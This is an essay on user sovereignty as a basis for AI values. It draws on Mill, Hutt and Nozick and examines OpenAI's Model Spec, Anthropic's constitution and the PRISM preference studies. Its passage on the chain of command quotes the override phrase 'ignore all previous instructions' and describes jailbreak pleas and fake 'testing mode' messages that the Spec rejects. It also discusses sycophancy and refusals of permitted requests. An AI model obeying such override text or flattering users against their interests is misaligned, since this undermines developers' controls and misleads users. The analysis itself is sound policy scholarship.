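# User sovereignty and consumer choice as a basis for legitimate AI values

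## The argument that each user should set the values of their own AI

User sovereignty is the view that individual users have the rightful authority to set the values of the AI that serves them. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a diet or a difficult letter should get help on their own terms, not terms set by the company that built it or by the state. The view takes its name and much of its reasoning from consumer sovereignty, the economic idea that buyers' choices should direct what firms produce and that buyers are the best judges of their own welfare. It also draws on the older liberal claim that adults may run their own lives as they please, provided they do not harm anyone else. On rival views, moral experts, a democratic public or the company should decide the AI's values.

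### What an AI's values are, and who can set them

"Values" here means the parts of an AI's behaviour that people with different convictions would want to be different. Readers can follow the argument without deciding whether a language model really holds values. Refusals are the obvious example, such as whether a model will write a cruel joke. Assumptions are less visible, such as whether a recipe for a healthy dinner can include meat. Recommendations also vary, and a user who describes a quarrel with their mother may be advised to apologise or to keep their distance. On a contested question such as abortion, a model can take a side, lay out several positions or change the subject.

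An AI's values can be set at several points, the first of which is training. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes two common techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns from many individual human judgements, and the norms stay implicit in them. In constitutional AI, the developers write the norms down as a list of principles in ordinary language. Neither technique determines whose values are used, since philosophers or the general public could supply the judgements or draft the list.

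After training, the company can add rules, such as instructions that accompany every conversation. Users can also write instructions, in a settings page or in the chat. Some assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations and adapt to it. Users can also choose another model, including an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

The company that makes an AI has most of the power over its values, because it controls the training and its own rules and decides how far the user's instructions reach. Bounds are the limits that no user can change, and the default is the behaviour a user gets without setting anything. Customization means changes that the user makes on purpose. Personalization is broader and covers any adaptation to one user, whether the user asked for it or the system inferred it. The difference matters for user sovereignty because when a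 system guesses someone's politics from old chats and adjusts its answers, the user hasn't chosen that change.

The argument for user sovereignty is about legitimacy, which means the rightfulness of someone's authority to decide, as distinct from whether the decision is a good one. A company might pick excellent values for its AI and still have no right to pick them for everybody. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws a similar distinction between alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, and legitimacy, which concerns by what right anyone sets those objectives. But Abiri uses the word in a sociological sense, in which power is legitimate when the people under it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. The argument for user sovereignty is about whether the authority is in fact rightful, and the public can be wrong about that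 because it may have been fooled.

Abiri's main example, social media, still applies to AI. Social media gave people far more access and reach, but the platforms still faced a crisis of trust because the public asked why a handful of firms should govern online speech. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such bodies can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but cannot justify the company having that power. AI companies that write "constitutions" for their models must also justify their power to set the rules. Abiri's solution is public authorship, which would place the rules in institutions that people already recognise and give people a way to contest the results. User sovereignty responds to the same complaint by letting each user write their own rules.

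### Mill, Hutt and Nozick

The argument draws on the liberal harm principle. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. Others may argue or plead with a person for his own good, but they may not compel him, because "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill limited the principle to adults, and to conduct that directly affects only the person or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

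Mill wanted people protected from public opinion as much as from the law. He thought social pressure carries lighter penalties than the state does but is harder to escape, and that it presses everyone into a few moulds. This makes his argument more useful to advocates of user sovereignty than one aimed only at governments, because the companies that run popular chatbots are not governments.

Mill also argued that there should be different "experiments of living", so that people can find out in practice what various ways of life are worth. He thought custom is some evidence of what works, but the experience behind it may be narrow or misread, or it may suit most characters but not a particular person's. And a person who follows even a good custom merely because it is the custom learns nothing from it, because judgement develops only with use. This last reason would hold even if there were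 perfect moral experts. It is also a slight problem for user sovereignty, because users who never change their AI's default values don't practise their judgement just by being free to change them.

Mill called trade "a social act" that falls in principle within society's jurisdiction, and he defended free trade by its results rather than by the liberty principle. But he thought that a ban making a commodity impossible or difficult to get infringes the buyer's liberty. His example is poison. The state may require a warning label, since the buyer cannot wish not to know what he has bought, and it may require the seller to keep a register of purchasers, but requiring a doctor's certificate in every case would go too far. Applied to AI, this reasoning provides a strong argument against a law that forbids models with unpopular values, no objection to compulsory labels, and only a weak argument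 against a company that declines to sell such a model.

The economist William Harold Hutt applied Mill's idea of individual sovereignty to consumers, and brought the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" into use with his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* traces Hutt's debt to Mill, whose *On Liberty* Hutt considered the most important book of the nineteenth century. The phrase did not impress early reviewers. One wrote in *The Economic Journal* that he could not understand it, and Jacob Viner thought "individual" sovereignty would have been a better term.

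Hutt defined consumers as sovereign so long as they have not, as citizens, handed over to the state the power they exercise by buying or declining to buy. Under this definition, citizens must first decide politically which matters to leave to purchasers, and that decision cannot itself be a purchase. Hutt considered electors' sovereignty and consumers' sovereignty complementary, and he wanted a strong constitutional state to enforce competition against cartels and trade unions. Anyone who cites consumer sovereignty as a reason to keep politics out of AI altogether ignores the citizen's role in Hutt's definition.

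Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave the idea a different form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that the last part of his book sketches a framework in which people found, join and leave communities as they choose. Each community has its own rules, and the framework only keeps the peace and protects the freedom to enter and exit. Nobody knows what sort of community suits people, who vary so much, so it makes sense to let them try many and see which ones keep their members. Nozick asked readers to picture cavemen sitting down to design the best possible society for all time, and then asked whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The same question applies to a committee that drafts one set of values for every user of a chatbot.

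Some people will not accept the framework. Nozick called those who would force everyone into one pattern "imperialistic" utopians, and his reply to them was roughly that you can't satisfy everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this reply. If the framework restrains such people because coercion is wrong, then it depends on the moral case for liberty, which Nozick had hoped to do without. He might answer that anyone who appreciates how little we know has good reason not to impose a vision on others. That will persuade people who have doubts, but not someone who is certain which values every AI should have. The advocate of user sovereignty also needs a moral premise to answer that person.

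Nozick and Mill also support different conclusions about AI. A community in Nozick's framework may have very strict rules because its members chose to join and can leave. By the same reasoning, a company may build a prudish or vegan AI that no user can alter, so long as users can switch to another. Nozick's framework therefore supports a choice among AIs. Full user sovereignty goes further and gives users control over the values of the particular AI they use. Mill's emphasis on people exercising their own judgement supports this better than Nozick's framework does.

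### The premises

Put together and adapted to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. People reasonably disagree about values.
2. Each person has authority over their own affairs.
3. The values a user sets for their AI affect mainly that user.
4. The choice is real and secure: alternatives exist, the user can reach them, and nobody can take the choice away at will.
5. The preferences behind the choice are the user's own.
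6. Private choices of this kind, added together, leave common life intact.

Therefore each user has the rightful authority to set the values of the AI that serves them.

Only the premise about authority over one's own affairs is purely moral. The premise that people reasonably disagree combines the fact that they disagree with a judgement that their reasons are good enough that neither side may dismiss the other as confused. Steingrüber and Baum explain why disagreement matters in arguments like this one. Proof that certain values were objectively correct would justify building them into an AI, whether or not anyone had voted for them. Reasonable disagreement leaves us uncertain which values are correct, and without proof there is a "justificatory gap". Defenders of democratic approaches propose to fill this gap with a collective decision, while defenders of user sovereignty propose to let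 each user decide. The gap extends beyond moral philosophy because an AI also needs norms of law and politeness, and people disagree about those norms and about which should take priority when they conflict.

The remaining premises are largely factual, though each includes a moral judgement. Whether a choice affects mainly the chooser depends on what the user does with the AI and on which effects count. Mill counted those that reach others "directly, and in the first instance". The liberal argument does not apply where an output harms a third party, meaning someone other than the user, as with Grok's image editing. Whether a choice is real and secure depends on the number of providers, how difficult it is to switch between them, and the terms of service. Whether a preference is the user's own is partly a matter of psychology, and this premise is open to John Kenneth Galbraith's objection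 that advertising creates the wants that producers then satisfy. The premise about common life concerns the combined effect of many choices, since a choice that is harmless when one person makes it may do harm when a whole electorate does. Cass Sunstein objects on this ground to information that each citizen filters to taste.

Because much of the argument depends on facts, it can succeed for one product and fail for another. A false factual premise does not necessarily refute the moral one. For example, if users cannot realistically leave an AI provider, the problem may be with the market, and the solution may be to make leaving easier.

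### Knowing best, having the right, and getting served

Defenders of consumer choice often fail to separate three claims: that users know best what is good for them, that users have a right to decide, and that markets respond to users. The reference article *Consumer Sovereignty* notes that economists have used the term both descriptively and normatively, and it is easy to slip from one use to the other.

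Some direct evidence supports the claim that users know best. Waldfogel (2005), in *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, compared what people buy for themselves with what they receive as gifts, and found that their own purchases produced between 10% and 18% more value per dollar spent. This is only modest support for letting users set their AI's values, because the study compares buyers with well-meaning friends and relatives, not with doctors or financial advisers. People can also judge a jumper soon after putting it on, whereas the effects of bad advice from an agreeable chatbot may take a year to show. Steingrüber and Baum add that anyone who relies on the claim that users know best must say whether people judge better typically or in the case at hand, and must account for the times when people seem to choose against their own interests.

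The claim that users have a right to decide can hold even if they often choose badly. The economist Abba Lerner, who was at the London School of Economics with Hutt's circle in the 1930s, recalled telling a teacher that he wanted something and hearing her reply, "You do not want that." He wrote that he would have minded less if she had said he could not have it. Mill treated a voluntary choice as evidence that the thing chosen is at least endurable to the chooser, and he based his whole theory on utility in a broad sense, but the principle he built on it forbids compulsion even when the person is mistaken. Hutt did not assume that consumers know best. He thought that other people mould our tastes and complained of the "appalling taste of today", but held that we must tolerate it. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, therefore reads him as a writer on power in a free society who gave only passing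 attention to consumers' welfare or to efficiency.

Markets respond to users according to how much they spend. Frank Fetter, an American economist, wrote in 1905 that the market is a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote", and Ludwig von Mises took up the comparison. Under this system, rich people have far more votes than poor people. Hutt acknowledged the problem in a letter of 1932, where he compared competition to the ballot box, "excluding the complication of unequal distribution of wealth". That is a major omission. His answer, as Desmarais-Tremblay reports it, was that poor people mostly buy goods that become cheaper to make in quantity, so their numbers lead the market to serve their tastes. That may hold for AI to some extent, because a company can spread the cost of training one model over many users. But it gives the company reason to serve large groups of paying users,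 and little reason to serve someone with unusual values and a free account.

Hutt was not very firmly committed to equal voices in politics either. He criticised apartheid as unjust, and the South African government at one point revoked his passport, but he later proposed weighting votes by income or taxes paid to offset the enfranchisement of black citizens. User sovereignty gives each user equal authority over their own AI, and a market that tracks spending perfectly would not deliver that equality.

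People's choices may also be weaker evidence of what they want than they seem. Nozick noted that about 6% of adult Israelis in the 1970s lived in kibbutzim, and took this as a fair sign of how many people would choose socialism if offered an attractive version of it. Similar reasoning would count every user who keeps an AI's default values as endorsing them. Some surely do, but others keep the defaults because they haven't found the settings page.

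### When a refusal imposes someone else's values

The sharpest complaint against AI companies concerns refusals. Steingrüber and Baum, who ask whether experts or the affected public should determine an AI's norms, give two examples. A personal assistant will not let its user buy meat because its alignment forbids it, and a language model will not gender an email draft when the user asks it to. In both cases the user is constrained by norms they do not accept. Since nobody can prove those norms correct, whoever chose them seems to have imposed their own values on the user.

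Steingrüber and Baum think that the complaint that values are "imposed" on users is better put in terms of coercion, the restriction of someone's freedom to act as they desire, than in terms of authority. A teacher has authority to give pupils instructions that they then have reason to follow, but an AI that refuses a request gives no instructions. Similarly, a self-driving car that keeps to a speed limit does not order the person inside to slow down; it just goes slower. The coercer, if there is one, is the person or organisation that set the norms, and the AI is only the means. Indirect coercion is still coercion, as when an abusive partner limits what someone can do with their bank account.

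Whether an AI assistant's refusal to order meat is coercive depends on what else the user can do. If another AI will order it, or the user can easily walk to a shop, the refusal isn't coercive, just as a vegan supermarket or a bowling club with a dress code isn't. If the assistant has become the standard way to shop, in law or in practice, and is hard to avoid, the refusal may well be coercive.

If the market is healthy, a company's refusal to let users alter its AI is not coercive, so the coercion argument gives the company no reason to allow it. If the market is unhealthy, the most direct remedy is a wider range of AIs with different alignments, along with safeguards against monopoly and against systems that are "too uniformly aligned". Steingrüber and Baum suggest this remedy. In both cases the argument supports Nozick's freedom to leave, but not users' control over the AI they already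 have.

Some libertarians would not go even that far. The economist Murray Rothbard argued against Hutt in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that a producer who withholds labour, land or capital is exercising sovereignty over their own person and property. By that standard, a company that will not write the gendered email is also exercising sovereignty, and the real coercion would be a law that forced it to write one. This seems right for one small firm among many, but it is much less convincing for a firm whose product people cannot do without. Hutt would have been unlikely to support it in that case, since he reproached Mill for tolerating "economic coercion" by private groups.

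The bank account comparison hides another disagreement, about whether an AI assistant is more like the account or more like a shop that someone else owns. The money in the account belongs to the person, and the abuser blocks their access to it. An open-weight model on the user's own computer is close to the account. A chatbot on a company's servers looks more like the shop, at least until it holds the user's files and correspondence and handles their payments. A refusal then begins to block the user's own affairs as well as withholding a service.

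Even if a refusal is coercive, it could still be justified. Steingrüber and Baum find a tension in the complaint, because those who make it cite moral uncertainty to deny that the company can justify its norms, yet are quite sure that coercion is wrong. The tension is probably not fatal, because people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. But a company might respond to moral uncertainty with a decision rule such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. Under this rule, the company scores each option on every moral view, weights each score by how credible the view is, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a company gives 30% credence to a view on which helping to buy meat scores −10, and 70% to a view on which it scores +1, with refusal at zero on both. Helping scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 1 = −2.3, so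 under this rule the assistant should refuse, even though the company thinks buying meat is probably not wrong.

That is a reason for the company to choose one norm over another. It is hard to see how it gives the company the right to choose for its customers, and Steingrüber and Baum allow for the objection that it is the wrong kind of justification. They also doubt the democratic alternative. A vote needs rules, which somebody may reasonably reject, and whatever everyone can agree on may be too little to govern an AI's behaviour. User sovereignty avoids the second problem, because users need not agree with one another, but it doesn't avoid the first. Someone who thinks it wrong for an AI to help anybody with a certain act will not accept "let each user decide" as neutral, and Hutt's citizens would have to decide together to leave the matter to users.

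The coercion test also works better for refusals than for the rest of an AI's values. A user who meets a refusal knows about it and can go elsewhere, but one who doesn't notice that their assistant leans slightly towards one kind of advice on marriage, or one side of a political question, has no reason to leave, however many other AIs are available. Mill's condition that consent be undeceived and his remark about the label on the poison both apply here, so a company that wants to rely on its users' freedom to choose has to tell them what they are choosing.

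## OpenAI's offer of customization within bounds

OpenAI has spent several years trying to give users a say over its models' values, and has done much of this in public. It set out the idea in February 2023, less than three months after it launched ChatGPT. Users had been sharing answers they considered politically biased or offensive, and OpenAI accepted that many of the complaints were valid in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It promised to improve the default behaviour, so that more people would find ChatGPT respectful of their values "out of the box", and to release an upgrade that would let users define their AI's values within broad bounds. It also wanted the public to have some influence over both the defaults and the bounds.

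The promise about users' own values comes closest to user sovereignty. OpenAI wrote that an AI should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society", which would mean allowing outputs that other people, OpenAI included, might strongly disagree with. It also warned that extreme customization could enable malicious uses and "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Mill's harm principle permits limits on malicious use because it harms other people. Sycophancy mostly harms the user who asked for it, so Mill would allow warnings and arguments against it but not compulsion.

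OpenAI did not want to set the bounds alone. Its Charter commits it to "avoid undue concentration of power", and it thought that making all these decisions itself would break that commitment. It wanted to hear from users and from other people its systems affect, which goes beyond user sovereignty by giving non-users a voice.

### From society's limits to the company's

OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (January 2025) described ChatGPT as a tool that users can personalize within "broad, common-sense boundaries laid out in our usage policies". OpenAI wrote these boundaries itself, since society publishes no list of limits for chatbots. New settings let users describe the traits they wanted, how ChatGPT should talk to them and any rules it should follow. The examples, a scientist who wants a lab assistant and a carer who wants a supportive tone, had little to do with contested values.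 OpenAI compared ChatGPT to a democracy, which honours differences of opinion, but did not mention that citizens of a democracy also choose who makes the laws.

The detailed rules are in the Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in May 2024 to describe how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced the February 2025 edition, which let users and developers "fully customize model behavior within boundaries set by platform-level rules", meaning rules set by OpenAI. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the ranking of instructions now contained every rule, including some that had previously stood outside it, so whoever held the platform level could change the rest.

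OpenAI dealt with part of this problem in September 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it renamed the top level "root" and placed it above the system messages that OpenAI can add to a conversation. Since then, no message is supposed to override a root rule, though OpenAI can still change one by publishing a new edition of the Spec.

The current edition of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's report on the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This is a franker description than the 2023 one and a more modest offer, because directing a model's work is less than defining its values.

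### The chain of command

The Spec ranks instructions in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest edition with the previous one and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", so the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) is still a good guide to it.

The model first collects every instruction that might apply to a request, from the Spec and from messages by OpenAI, the user and the developer (a business or programmer who builds an application on OpenAI's models). Quoted text, web pages and attached files have no authority unless someone with authority grants it to them. The model then discards any instruction that conflicts with one with higher authority, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake. It follows the rest.

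| Level | Who writes the instructions | Who can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec | Nobody | No detailed instructions for making weapons |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | Only OpenAI | No erotica outside contexts such as art or science |
| Developer | The developer, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; developers can replace the defaults | An app that answers only questions about cooking |
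| User | The user, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and developers; users can replace the defaults, but only explicitly | Balance on political questions |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Users and developers, even by implication | No swearing |

OpenAI tries to put as many of its own instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. But users rank below developers. If a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives only hints, a pupil who types "ignore all previous instructions" and demands the solution should still get a hint. Few people would object to that. In a more troubling example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the developer's instruction.

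OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". This is an argument from consumer sovereignty. Like the coercion test, it works better for restrictions than for slants, since a user who hears a confident case against affirmative action may take it for the model's ordinary answer. OpenAI rules out third-party customization that would bias answers this way in ChatGPT itself, where users expect objectivity, so a user who knows about the problem can use ChatGPT instead.

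OpenAI's commitment that customization and personalization in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the guideline level is hard to reconcile with user control. Read literally, it would stop a user's settings from changing the default of political balance, which sits one level above guidelines, yet the same document lets users customize that default to match their preferred viewpoints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says its commitments for ChatGPT include a promise never to use system messages to compromise objectivity. The commitment on customization is therefore probably meant to restrain OpenAI, since applying it to users as well would let them change very little besides ChatGPT's manner.

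### A pirate, an essay and a bomb

If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear, because the request implicitly overrides a guideline that discourages swearing. Only an explicit instruction overrides the user-level default against abuse. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and it should oblige. It should not help anyone taunt a schoolmate for being gay, because the rule against demeaning protected groups is at the root level, which users cannot override.

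Users can also mostly decide whether a political essay is one-sided. By default, the model should lay out the main positions on a moral or political dispute without taking one, but a user can explicitly ask for a single side. Under a separate provision, the model should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's examples include an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys and a speech in favour of an election candidate. The model should even write a case that Stalin was a good leader, while noting that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths.

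A root rule forbids the model from writing political persuasion aimed at a particular person or demographic group, even when a user asks to be persuaded himself. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The approved answer offers general arguments for the other candidate but doesn't tailor them to him. The father is harming nobody, but the model can't distinguish him from someone who gets a tailored message by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

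The third user asks for the steps to build a bomb. A root rule forbids detailed, actionable instructions for harming people, and neither the user nor a developer can override it. The model should disregard a plea that thousands will die if it refuses, a clever reading of the Spec, or a system message announcing a special testing mode. It can offer help with a related safe topic. In milder cases, the user's apparent purpose matters. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get an answer, even though a thief could send the same message. OpenAI treats the thief's message as misuse by a human rather than a fault in the model.

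The rulings on the pirate and the bomb fit Mill's harm principle, but some of OpenAI's other hard rules restrict choices that mainly affect the user. A root rule added in October 2025 bars the model from any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and no adult can switch this off. The system-level rule on erotica also restricts private reading, and OpenAI has shelved the adult mode that would have relaxed it. There may be good reasons for both rules. Someone who thinks relationships sustain our capacity to govern ourselves could defend the first as protecting autonomy, but Mill's principle doesn't supply that reason.

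Of the two dangers in the 2023 warning, OpenAI has addressed misuse with hard rules and sycophancy with a default that users can override. OpenAI's March 2026 account lists avoiding sycophancy among these defaults, so a user who explicitly asks for flattery can presumably have it. Mill would probably approve of treating the two dangers differently, though this fits awkwardly with the rule about relationships.

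### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the latest revision to the growing consequences of models' actions. A model that acts in the world will face situations its instructions don't cover, so it needs to understand people's intentions and values. The new edition organizes the rules around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

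Some of the changes give users more control. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects, such as deleting files or sending emails, from the root level to the user level, so a user can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this but relays the view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do.

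OpenAI has also added guidance on memory, which covers how earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request, and should do so silently or naturally where it can. This makes conversation smoother, but it is personalization rather than customization, and silent use makes it harder for users to notice and object to what the model has inferred about them.

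The new edition guards against excessive inference by warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it and help them think, but the decision stays with the user, which is roughly where Mill drew the line.

All of this describes intended behaviour. KIberblick notes that OpenAI concedes its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind a new edition or teach unintended behaviour, so users may lack control that the Spec grants them.

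### Other ways to divide the authority

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed a different division in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). In their scheme, states first set restrictions that nobody can personalise away, such as those on illegal content. Model providers then add their own restrictions or requirements, and users tailor the model within those limits.

The main difference from OpenAI's arrangement is at the top, where OpenAI gives the state no level of its own in the chain of command. The law enters through a system-level rule, written by OpenAI, that requires the model to operate within applicable legal limits. The scheme of Kirk and colleagues gives a much clearer meaning to "limits defined by society", at least in a democracy. In a dictatorship, the top layer could consist of censorship. OpenAI's October 2025 edition partly addresses this problem. When local law requires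 the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information it removed and why.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that also works in layers. A short list of hard constraints applies to everybody. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust or restrict its default behaviour, and users can adjust it further within the business's limits, for example by asking for crude language or blunt feedback. Anthropic leaves much of the rest to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. A model with good judgement may handle unforeseen requests better, but its users will find it harder to predict which changes it will accept, and its judgement comes from the company's training.

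### Why user choice cannot justify the bounds

All these arrangements pose the same problem for user sovereignty, because a user's choice can legitimate only what the user had a chance to choose. Someone who sets ChatGPT to argue like a socialist has authorised the socialist arguments, but not the rule on tailored persuasion or OpenAI's decision to make political balance the default for everyone else.

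Subject to the root rules, the October 2025 edition of the Spec "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the system, the developer and the user. Users therefore have authority that OpenAI gave them and can take back, whereas under user sovereignty the authority starts with the user.

Defaults, like bounds, need a justification that doesn't depend on users having chosen them. Users can change defaults, but many never will, and OpenAI itself has described a model's defaults as powerful.

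In the March 2026 account, OpenAI says it doesn't train models to obey only the instructions it thinks are good for society because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The chain of command spares OpenAI from judging most requests, but someone still has to decide that the rule on companionship is a root rule and political balance is a default. Making those decisions still means adjudicating morality, though over a narrower range. Within OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the result. People outside the company can send feedback.

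### The survey of August 2025

OpenAI's main answer so far is to ask the public. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before the February 2025 edition. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a larger effort that recruited over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

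The participants, who didn't read the Spec, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion. Every prompt came with four responses. OpenAI had generated three of these to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four, gave their reasons, and scored and wrote criteria for a good response. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and compared the two rankings.

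On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random rankings would score 50%, so 80% is good but leaves a lot of disagreement. The ranking model had also previously learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement could come from that training and not from the text of the Spec.

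OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher read the responses as a whole, and in an automated process a model suggested edits and tested whether they raised agreement. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated process missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI's release notes for the September 2025 edition list clearer wording about confidential system and developer messages, along with several other improvements based on the public input. The October 2025 edition still barred tailored political persuasion and most erotica, both in areas where participants had disagreed with the Spec.

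The survey gives some evidence that people would like many of OpenAI's rules, but not that OpenAI has the right to make them. OpenAI chose the participants, the prompts and the method, and it kept the final decision. It also stated that proposed changes are less likely to succeed at higher levels of the hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the bounds, the part of the Spec that most needs another source of authority because users can't change it themselves.

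OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations, but only because people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. It also admits that it never took the final proposals back to the participants. A larger sample and a second round of questions would improve the evidence about what people want, but the exercise would still be advisory. OpenAI suggests that later work might define several sets of defaults, each for a different outlook. This would do more for user sovereignty because users could choose among them.

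### Bounded choice in liberal societies

A defender of OpenAI can reply that most choices in a liberal society are made within bounds and are still worth having. Drivers choose their destination and route even though they did not set the speed limits. Mill would let people buy poison, but only with a warning label and a record of the sale. Hutt's consumers are sovereign only over the matters that citizens have left to the market.

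This is a good answer to the charge that bounded customization is a sham, but it does less to justify the particular bounds. Drivers can vote out the politicians who set the speed limit, and they can contest a fine before a judge who doesn't work for the police. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law. The comparison partly holds because the rules are public, changes have to be explicit, and users can point to the text when a model breaks it. But OpenAI writes, interprets and amends the Spec, and the people subject to it have no vote.

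Private bodies often set rules for their customers without holding elections. OpenAI can defend its rules as the bowling club can defend its dress code, to the extent that its users have real alternatives. This defense would rely on Nozick's freedom to leave, and the customization settings would add nothing to it.

Some of OpenAI's bounds need more justification than others. It matters little who wrote the rule against helping to build bombs, because almost any authority would forbid such help and a democratic state could require a company to refuse it. Reasonable people disagree about the rules on erotica, companionship and tailored political argument, and such disagreement was the reason for leaving values to users. To justify these rules, OpenAI needs more than an advisory survey. It needs either a public decision in their favor or a market in which users can realistically switch to a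 competitor.

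## The PRISM experiments on what users want and what personalization gives them

The case for user sovereignty is much stronger if people want different things from an AI. If nearly everybody wanted the same behaviour, a company could provide it, and it would matter less who had the authority to choose. The broad agreement in OpenAI's survey of August 2025 is mild evidence that people want similar behaviour. A series of experiments called PRISM gives a more detailed picture and also tests whether a model tuned to one person pleases that person more than a model tuned to everyone.

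The idea behind PRISM was that training on human feedback already favours particular people. When Kirk and colleagues proposed layered limits on personalization in 2023, they cited a project in which roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback, and complained of a "tyranny of the crowdworker". They argued that tuning models to individual users would make the models more useful and give users more control. They also distinguished tuning a model to someone's values from tuning it to their preferred style, such as short or formal answers. Most of what the later experiments measured looks more like style than values.

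### 1,500 people and their ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023 for the original dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They came from 75 countries and included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, but the group as a whole skewed toward white, Western and educated people.

Each participant wrote a short "constitution", a few sentences on how an AI should always behave, and scored the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. They then held about six live conversations, two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on a controversial subject. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they liked best.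 The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 45 per person.

Participants largely agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, and gave these qualities average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether it should align with their own values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. So many people don't much want what user sovereignty would give them. They could still have a right to it, as people who never vote still have the right to vote.

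No model pleased everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model would have been a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. Some of this variation reflects what people asked about and how well each model happened to answer, but Kirk and colleagues also found that people disagreed about answers to the same question, such as whether God exists. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected ratings from many people for each answer, likewise reports that people often disagree about which of two answers to an open-ended question is better.

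Some apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores between 15 and 90 points apart. The search only looked for gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistency is. But a model that learns from one person's ratings will also learn from the inconsistent ones.

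### What people asked for in their own words

The constitutions show participants' values better than the ratings do, because participants could ask for things no model had offered them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 constitutions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49%. Every other value appeared in less than a quarter, including friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

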